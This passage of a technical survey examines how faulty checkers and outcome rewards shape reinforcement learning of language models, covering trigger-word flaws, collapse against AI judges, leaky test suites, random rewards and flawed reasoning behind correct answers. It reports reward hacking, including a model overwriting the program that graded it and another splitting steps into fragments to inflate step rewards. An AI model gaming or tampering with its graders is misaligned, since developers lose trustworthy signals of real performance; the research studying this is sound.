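Other experiments with random errors mostly agree, with some exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing every score in up to 15 percent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 percent of individual scores lowered it by 3 to 4.7. One possible reason is that reversing one score in a group of eight failures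 can strongly reward a wrong answer, whereas reversing all eight leaves the scores equal and has no effect.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The derivation assumed that every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the 49 accepted wrong attempts in the example all use one trick that the checker always accepts, and that it rejects every other wrong attempt. The checker still accepts 5 percent of wrong attempts, and J is still 0.75. But right answers pass only 80 percent of the time, so their average advantage is +0.735, compared with +0.935 for the trick. The trick is also more common than right answers. Training would favour both over ordinary failures, but it would favour the trick more.

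In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately created errors of this kind. They call an error *systematic* if it depends on something in the question or the response, such as a particular word. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each on sums of several decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They then tested both models on 500 new sums.

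| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
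| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still more than 13 points behind when half of its correct attempts went unrewarded. The systematic false positives did much more damage. Under the "within 10 percent" rule, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50. That left almost no differences in score to learn from, so accuracy plateaued.

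The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned different ways of answering along with them. The model trained with "Certainly" put the word at the front and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly. The model trained with "python" wrote a short program, which was never run, and made up the output. Training had therefore reinforced a method that nearly always gives a wrong sum.

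Egashira and colleagues measured this link between a trigger and success by the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing it. They trained 51 more OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

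Two of these phrases show that J is a poor guide to how much harm a faulty checker does. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of the untrained model's responses and "let me verify" in 5.9 percent, with almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14). Training with the first phrase led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and its accuracy ended at about 2 percent. With the second, accuracy ended at 89 percent. At the start of training, the checker for "reason step by" accepted roughly 13 percent of wrong answers, so its J was about 0.87. A checker that randomly accepted half of wrong answers had a lower J, 0.5, but did almost no harm by comparison.

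Developers would see the problem if they kept measuring J during training, because the false-positive rate climbs towards 100 percent as the policy adopts the trigger. But a measurement taken before training can even rank two checkers in the wrong order. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but the trained models were worse. The one-sided rule apparently taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

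Systematic false negatives were far less dangerous, because the policy could learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo found a way to fool the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. A checker that rejected every right answer in a whole subject would do more harm, because the policy would have no way to avoid the rejections and nothing to learn from.

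Whether a trigger does harm also depends on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in its answers, so that flaw had no effect on it. The same model collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer and would have earned little extra reward by improving. OLMo3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse as the smaller models.

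### Collapse against AI judges

Policies have found flaws similar to trigger words in the AI judges that developers use, although nobody put them there deliberately. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that was vulnerable to stock openings, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained policies on mathematics problems in ten runs, using a judge that answered yes or no. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the habit became fixed within about 170 steps. The judge was equally flawed in all ten runs, so whether a policy found the flaw early enough seems to have been a matter of luck.

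Huang and colleagues saw the same thing with the small judge they had trained to give better verdicts. The reward kept rising, but from about step 450 it no longer tracked the true success rate. In the same study, the reward from a judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning did keep tracking it. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers still helps to predict the outcome of training, but only roughly. In another set of experiments, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse, and training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

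A model that can change the test program doesn't need to write code that passes the original tests. Wu and Tang gave a small model, Phi-4-mini, coding tasks in which it could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts to cheat failed and it went back to normal solutions, but it later succeeded. By the end, it cheated in 99.9 percent of attempts and actually solved 1.2 percent of the problems. But when Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models a similar opportunity, only two learned to use it. In a second experiment, they first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

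### A real test suite with real gaps

Ordinary test suites contain no magic word, but they too accept wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested how such gaps affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and the standard for judging them before collecting the data.

The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A separate project, MBPP+, provides roughly a hundred extra tests for each problem. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same: the 250 training tasks, the 400 steps of GRPO, the five random seeds and the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade both groups on 292 problems that neither had trained on.

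During training, the models with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the others. On the new problems, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90 percent interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any loss below 1.5 points, and the upper limit for the loss was 0.75. The gaps in the original tests therefore inflated the training score but did no detectable harm to the models' ability.

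The study is well designed, and its null result rules out serious damage, but it can't show that better tests are worthless. Training improved the models by only about 2 points on the new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

The original tests did reward programs that had real bugs. Zhang's team of AI assistants, working under rules that Zhang approved, examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. They confirmed real bugs in 47.6 percent (interval 36.4 to 60.5). Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. For example, some tests used inputs that the task didn't allow or required one particular convention. The confirmed share was 68.8 percent under the first version of the rules but fell as the team found more cases in which the extra tests were at fault. The same procedure gave 45.4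 percent for a DeepSeek coding model and 62.8 percent for a small Llama model, whose audit was the least thorough.

Zhang's evidence suggests that rewarding so much wrong code did little harm because training didn't teach the models to exploit gaps in the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was already at its usual level in the first steps and didn't grow. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent false positives, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs as among the trained models'. The 55 buggy programs on the worst task were all different, so the policy had not settled on one trick.

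This fits well with Egashira's results. "Python" worked on every sum, so every reward for it strengthened the same habit. By contrast, a gap in one MBPP problem's tests lets through a mistake specific to that problem, which earns no reward on the next one. In about 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to suspect code. But those updates had little in common that the model could generalise.

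Zhang also looked for growth over 800 steps in the two other models and found none. The test was sensitive enough to be meaningful for the DeepSeek model, but for Llama it would have missed a four-point rise about 63 percent of the time. There was a hint that the first model had improved less on the new problems whose original tests had gaps, but the DeepSeek model showed the opposite, so this is probably noise.

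Developers can find many of these gaps before training, with little compute. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks that ranked higher on this count tended to have more false positives later, with a correlation of 0.80.

### Random rewards that raise scores

When J is zero, the theory predicts no learning. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

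Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall to the lower limit of 0.72. Random increases therefore take full effect, while clipping cuts off some of the random decreases, so whatever the model already tends to do becomes more common. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to suit these problems.

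Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest from memory for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 percent. On new problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards push Qwen2.5 from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers.

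*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both accounts. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and with training data it considers uncontaminated. It attributes the gains to the change in output variety, which it says can help strong models but not weak ones.

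A newer experiment makes it unlikely that memory of the training problems explains all of the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random strings of tokens and rewarded its responses by coin toss. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The prompts contained no problems to remember, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

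The dispute is still open, and more than one explanation could be right, since the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. It doesn't overturn the analysis of J, which concerns the information in the score, because these gains seem to come from the starting model and the training procedure. But an improvement on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward was good unless random rewards fail to produce the same improvement. Rad's and Lv's experiments both pass this check. In Rad's, the model gained only 0.6 points when J was zero, and in Lv's, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing once half of the questions had reversed scores.

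### Which errors do lasting harm

Most of these results fit a simple rule. A scoring error is dangerous when it rewards a behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally, that passes more often than its ordinary attempts, and that works across many tasks. Random errors and false negatives reward no such behaviour. The gaps in MBPP's tests let many wrong solutions pass, but what exploited a gap in one task didn't carry over to others. The near-miss rule, the word "python" and the empty response to a weak judge all met the conditions. Whether the policy then stalls or collapses depends on whether the behaviour interferes with doing the task.

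Even the harmless kinds of error have drawbacks. Random errors slow training, and a developer who has a fixed budget or uses a KL penalty may end up with a worse model. Wrong reference answers also do damage that more training doesn't repair. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong ones, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

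It is unclear how far the rule extends. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were short mathematics problems. A more capable agent working for hours on a real project has many more ways to get a false pass, including some that would work on any task with the same kind of grader. But it also solves more tasks correctly, so exploiting the grader has less of an advantage. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for such agents, but no experiments that trained agents against verifiers with known errors.

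## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A checker that never misjudges a final answer will still accept any reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. This hardly matters to a designer who only wants the answer, but it matters a lot to a student learning from the solution or a developer reading a model's reasoning to find out how the model works. Several groups have therefore examined how much of the reasoning behind correct answers is sound.

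### An early comparison

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version imitated about 7,000 human-written solutions, which guided it on every step. Another version saw only five worked examples. It made 96 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle.

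People then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. They counted a solution as flawed if any step was false or had to be undone before the problem could be solved.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9 to 31.7) |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8 to 18.0) |
| Imitation, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6 to 19.6) |

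The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. The lower figure counts only flaws that both raters saw, and the higher one counts flaws that at least one saw. One flawed solution concerned a man who uses six face masks a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days.

The first two rows suggest that rewarding only answers leaves more bad reasoning in place. The third row is more reassuring, because training on final answers made a model that had already learned from human solutions more accurate and barely changed its flaw rate. Uesato and colleagues gave no flaw rate for the first model before its outcome training, so its reasoning may already have been flawed.

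"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" shows that a reward model can learn to judge individual steps from final answers alone. The model was trained to predict, after each step, whether the attempt would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but with the actual outcomes only 77 percent of the time. The paper suggests this may be because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. It also warns that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other settings, bad behaviour may raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

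### Olympiad problems

Wrong reasoning behind right answers is more common on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 204 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Of these problems, 146 required an answer and the rest required a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning with the official solutions at hand, and different people reviewed each verdict over three rounds. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

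| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (49.6%) |

(The paper's text says that 57.7 percent of the OpenMathReasoning solutions were flawed, but its table gives this as the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The flawed share of right answers would then be 42.3 percent.)

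The students classed about 60 percent of the flawed solutions as logical fallacies and 34 percent as guesses, such as spotting a pattern in a few cases and assuming that it always holds. The type of problem helps explain the zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of its problems ask for every function, or the largest number, with some property. The answer is often simple enough to guess from small cases, and the hard part is proving that no other answer works.

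Guo and colleagues describe these results as reward hacking. Their data can't establish that, because they examined only trained models. The same models might have guessed just as often before training.

### Which reasoning the score favours

These percentages also don't show whether an outcome reward encourages bad reasoning. That depends on how often sound and unsound reasoning each lead to the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* bases a theorem on this comparison. Let α be the chance that an attempt with sound reasoning gets the right answer, and β the chance that an attempt with unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β and the groups of attempts are large, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common.

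As with noisy checkers, whether training favors sound or flawed reasoning depends on Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The answer check is a crude test of the reasoning. Sound reasoning passes it with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β, so the index is α − β.

The olympiad data give a rough estimate of how often sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer. All 58 solutions with sound reasoning had the right answer, but so did 59 of the 88 with unsound reasoning. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) provide two more estimates in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*. They trained a model to write its reasoning as labelled steps, much like computer code, so that simple programs could check it. The tasks were medical calculations based on patients' notes. For some, the model had to apply a list of rules and add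 up the results, and for others it had to use a formula.

| Task and test of the reasoning | Right answers if it passed (α) | Right answers if it failed (β) | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems: every step follows | 100% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Medical rules: the model evaluated each rule once | 47% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Medical formulas: the written arithmetic is correct | 83% | 84% | −0.01 |

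On the first two tasks, solutions with sound reasoning were clearly more likely to reach the right answer. On the third, 49 percent of the solutions contained wrong arithmetic, but they were just as likely to be right as the others. The benchmark accepts numerical answers within a tolerance, so solutions with small errors may still have been marked correct. An outcome reward on that task would do almost nothing to train the model to write correct arithmetic.

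The estimates are rough because they pool different problems, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same one. An average can also hide an unusually successful bad method, such as the invalid shortcut that reached the right answer more often than a valid derivation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* assumes that α is greater than β and acknowledges that this can fail. A model may have learned false associations from its original training text that happen to give right answers, and outcome rewards would then strengthen them. If a model never reasons soundly about a problem, as in all 31 International Mathematical Olympiad solutions, there is no sound reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

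### How soundness changes during training

In the same paper, the researchers repeated *DAPO*'s training on Qwen2.5-32B and had a smaller AI model judge the reasoning in each solution several times. Among right answers to the training questions, the share with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

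They also compared the untrained model with the trained model published with *DAPO* on AIME problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved about as many as the trained one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could get some right by luck in that many attempts. When an attempt counted only if the judge also accepted its reasoning, the trained model solved more problems however many attempts both were allowed. Its advantage was less clear on easier problems, and it had none on Minerva, a test with many physics questions.

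This is better evidence about training than the olympiad audit because it includes the model before training. Its weak point is that DeepSeek had trained the judge on the output of its own R1 model, so the judge might be biased toward the long, self-checking style that this kind of reinforcement learning produces. The researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, though.

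### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model can also write reasoning that it doesn't need. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures that don't ask whether the steps are correct. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average over every cut-off point:

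$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how much two probabilities differ. Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. The divergence is 0.53 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability were 0.9 from the start, CIR would be zero, because the model had effectively settled on its answer before writing anything. Careful checking also lowers CIR. If a model settles its answer in the first tenth of the text and spends the rest confirming it, CIR falls to about 0.05, even if that first tenth was essential.

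Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to a conclusion, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 if they don't. Reasoning can pass with steps missing, and it can fail for a harmless reason, such as referring to "the matrix above" without copying it out.

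Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks, basing rewards only on the answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In a similar run with a Llama model, the reasoning for one number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the instructions.

The researchers then trained a second set of models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. The reasoning had therefore deteriorated mostly on tasks where the model didn't need it. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, training raised accuracy from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

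The starting model mattered too. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, with the answers left out, and then applied the usual outcome reward. Without this preparation, SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during reinforcement learning. With as few as two to eight traces, SR rose to between 0.45 and 0.5, and with 512 it reached about 0.75. The same outcome reward could therefore weaken or strengthen clear reasoning, depending on how the model reasoned at the start.

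### Mostly valid proofs from an outcome reward

The strongest evidence that outcome rewards can produce sound reasoning comes from artificial logic puzzles. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions, only one of which followed. Each wrong candidate had its own proof, complete except for one missing or altered premise, so the right one was hard to identify from superficial signs. The reward was 1 for choosing the right conclusion in the required format and 0 otherwise.

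In the setting the researchers audited, training raised accuracy from 34 to 90 percent and lengthened the average response from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens. With random rewards, accuracy stayed at 32 percent and responses became shorter. The longer reasoning therefore came from the information in the score, not just from the training procedure.

For the audit, the model made four attempts at each of 500 new puzzles, and 1,768 of the 2,000 attempts were right. A program extracted every plain assertion from these, about 50 per attempt, and a theorem prover checked them against the facts. It found that 94.6 percent were true. In 89.4 percent of the attempts, the model's earlier assertions were enough to prove its answer. The real figure may be higher, because the program didn't recognise some valid arguments, such as eliminating the other three options.

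The researchers also trained a model to imitate perfect proofs. It did better on the audit, where 98.2 percent of its assertions were true and 97.7 percent of its answers were supported. But its average score on eight general mathematics and science tests fell from 49 to 24 percent, while the outcome-trained model's rose to 56 percent.

The audit is more objective than an AI judge's opinion, but it is lenient about guessing. The prover checked whether each assertion followed from the puzzle's facts, so a correct guess still counted as valid.

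### Errors that the answer never used

A long piece of reasoning can contain many errors and still support its answer, because the model may abandon the lines of thought that contain them. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separated such errors from those in the steps that led to the answer. They used AI models to divide 1,260 reasoning traces into steps and link each step to the earlier steps it drew on. For the mathematics and science problems, another AI model judged whether each inference was valid.

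In the three models trained for long reasoning, 79.6 percent of the incorrect steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4 percent contributed to a wrong answer. The remaining 6.0 percent contributed to an answer that was still right, as the "2 days in a day" step did in the face-mask problem.

The models don't build on many of their errors because they correct themselves. They checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer 6 times. When a model explicitly replaced a step, the judge rated 64 percent of the original steps and 84 percent of the replacements as valid.

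Most errors that don't contribute to the answer are like the useless detour, whose rewards and penalties cancel out over many attempts. Errors that led to a right answer are more worrying because the score may depend on them.

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the gap between 49.6 percent for the olympiad problems and 94.6 percent for the logic puzzles arises because the first figure is a share of whole solutions and the second is a share of single assertions. Each puzzle attempt had about 50 assertions, so a 5.4 percent error rate means nearly three false statements per attempt on average. If errors were spread at random, only about 6 percent of the attempts would contain none. Errors probably cluster in a few bad attempts, so the true share is likely higher, but many attempts would still fail the graduate students' standard. The olympiad solutions had only about five steps on average.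 If each step had an independent 87 percent chance of being valid, about half of the solutions would be entirely sound.

An audit that relies on an AI judge could also report very different flaw rates for the same solutions depending on which model is the judge. Guo and colleagues asked several AI models to find the flawed solutions that the students had identified. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. QwQ-32B scored 53 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83 percent.

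The easier an answer is to guess, the smaller the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning. Suppose 40 percent of attempts are sound and always give the right answer. If unsound attempts succeed 5 percent of the time, 93 percent of right answers rest on sound reasoning. If they succeed 67 percent of the time, as in the olympiad data, only half do. The logic puzzles had just four options, but the trained model was so accurate that lucky guesses would account for only about 4 percent of its right answers, even if every wrong choice in the audit had been a blind guess.

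A small model seldom gets the right answer to a hard mathematics problem or deep logic puzzle without working through the steps, so rewarding the answer also rewards the work. On some of the tasks that Yu and colleagues used, however, the model could learn to give the answer directly, and the reward then did not depend on what it wrote beforehand.

### What reading the reasoning can't show

The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, and Lee and colleagues found some support for this. They used measurements of how much hiding one step changes the probabilities of words in later steps. These matched the links between steps in the text hardly any better than a simple rule that each step depends on the few just before it. An error could therefore have influenced the answer even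 if the text never seems to use it, and a step that looks essential could have had little effect.

Finding flawed reasoning in a trained model also doesn't show that the training caused it. To show that, researchers need the flaw rate before training and, ideally, a second model trained from the same starting point on a different reward. The olympiad and logic-puzzle audits didn't measure the reasoning before training. Yu and colleagues did, but their measures don't test whether the reasoning is correct.

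Predicting which errors training will make more common requires knowing how often each error appears in failed attempts as well as in those that reach the right answer. Someone who has listed every error behind the right answers therefore still needs to read the failed attempts just as carefully.

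## Correct steps inside failed attempts

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives an example of a correct step in a failed attempt. A model has to multiply 5 by 4 and add 3. It correctly writes 20, then adds 3 and gets 24. The answer is wrong, so GRPO gives every token a negative advantage and makes the correct "20" less likely along with the mistake.

But the successful attempts in the group also contain "20", so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel out, as they do for a useless detour. A correct step that is more common in successes than in failures still gains on average. This requires some successes, and it may not hold when failed attempts are longer and contain more steps of the same kind.

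### How much of a failed attempt is sound

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a step-scoring model to find the first error in 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems. In 88 percent of them, at least one correct step came before the error. On average, the correct opening made up 34 percent of the steps. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first errors in another set of failed attempts. More than 60 percent of those errors came after the 50th step, though elsewhere the paper puts this at over 70 percent. The steps were short because the researchers split the text at line breaks.

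In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied search agents, which send several queries to a search engine before answering a question. They counted a search as likely correct if every document it returned also appeared in a successful attempt at the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B, 44 percent of the penalised searches met this test, and early searches met it more often than late ones. The test is reasonable, since the researchers judged 89 of 100 such searches helpful and an AI judge put the share at 83 percent.

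However, a sound opening doesn't always help much. Liu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, then tried 32 continuations from the sound opening of each failed attempt. On 8 of the 30 problems, every original attempt had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. But those problems got up to 1,024 extra tries, and extra tries help even without a sound opening. In the same paper, one model solved 49 percent of AIME problems within 32 fresh attempts and 64 percent within 128. Yang and colleagues found that, on harder problems, continuing from the sound opening worked no better than starting again.

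### When every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, even if their first steps were correct. When Yang and colleagues trained on olympiad-level problems, more than 80 percent of the groups had no successes at the start of training. The share would be lower with ordinary training sets, because they had picked most of their problems on the basis that the model had failed them 64 or 128 times.

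Intervention Training (InT) tries to repair failed attempts one step at a time. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compares its own failed attempt with a reference solution, lists the steps that look wrong, and writes a replacement for the first one. The researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer. To test the repairs, they had the model continue from several starting points on 334 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts.

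| Starting point | Average success | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.0984% | 40 |
| Sound opening | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Sound opening and the original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Sound opening and a replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, with no reference solution to consult | 0.171% | 47 |

(Some of the averages are too low for the counts if each problem got 32 tries, as the paper states. Solving 29 problems once each would already give 0.27 percent. The averages may cover several failed attempts per problem.)

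Replacing one wrong step made success about 22 times as likely, but just deleting it had almost no effect. Penalizing only the wrong step would probably have done little on these problems, because the model had no better step to put in its place. Without the reference solution, the replacement made success only 2.4 times as likely, so the 22-fold gain reflects a hint from the solution as well as better credit assignment.

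For training, the researchers kept a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reached the right answer, which left 1,076 problems. They trained the model to imitate the sound opening followed by the replacement, deliberately leaving out the successful continuation, and then ran 400 steps of ordinary GRPO. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once after the imitation stage, but only 111 if it had also imitated the continuation. Yang and colleagues think that copying a whole solution narrows what the model later explores. Leaving out the opening also reduced the number solved, to 162, probably because the model then made different early mistakes that the replacement didn't fit.

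The original model averaged 25.1 percent across four sets of hard competition problems. GRPO alone raised this to 32.0, and InT followed by GRPO raised it to 34.9. The "nearly 14%" gain on olympiad problems in the paper's abstract compares the final model with the original one. On that 40-problem test, InT was only 2.2 points ahead of GRPO alone. Its advantage was much larger on the training problems, where it scored 28.8 percent against 13.5.

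When the researchers trained the model to imitate the reference solutions before GRPO, its average on the four tests was 21.2 percent, lower than before any training. This was probably because the solutions were written in a style that the model would hardly ever produce. InT changes much less, since a typical replacement has fewer than 200 tokens and attempts average nearly 7,000.

InT still needs a worked solution for every training problem. Most of the problems came with one, and Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the rest. Yang and colleagues didn't compare InT with training on a process reward model, because no high-quality one existed for their model.

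### Rewarding the sound opening

Liu and colleagues' method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), doesn't need a reference solution. A process reward model scores each step of a failed attempt, and the first step below 0.8 counts as the first error. Tokens before that error get a value of 0.5, and the rest of the failed attempt gets 0. Every token in a successful attempt gets 1. VPPO then averages the values within each attempt, averages those results across the group, and subtracts this baseline from every token's value.

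The table works this out for groups of eight in which the rewarded opening makes up 34 percent of each failed attempt.

| Successes out of 8 | Success | Opening of a failure | Rest of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +0.52 | +0.02 | −0.48 |
| 7 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.90 |

A group with no successes now affects the policy. On easy problems, however, the opening of a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues found that raising these negative values to zero worked better for a model that already followed instructions well.

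They also proved that the method can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in an artificial case, a branching tree of H steps where correct paths are rare. The number grows roughly like 2^H/H with only a final score, but roughly in proportion to H with rewards for sound openings. This is the same kind of gap as in the lock with 20 switches, and it depends on finding the first error reliably.

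The first version of VPPO also led to reward hacking. The model numbered its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the method rewarded everything before the first wrong step. The model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that text which would have been part of a large wrong step now counted as correct. To stop this, Liu and colleagues withheld the reward from the last tokens before the first wrong step, with the number withheld equal to the number of tokens in the question. The number of steps fell substantially, though they say the method still depends on the step format.

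With this change, VPPO beat GRPO on all three models. Average accuracy over eight mathematics tests rose from 33.7 to 35.4 percent, from 36.6 to 38.0, and from 42.9 to 44.8. The process reward model added only about 10 percent to the running time. The gains are modest, but knowing where the first error was does seem to matter. An older method that blended all the step scores into one number for the whole attempt did worse than GRPO on all three models.

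### How failures can turn credit against tools

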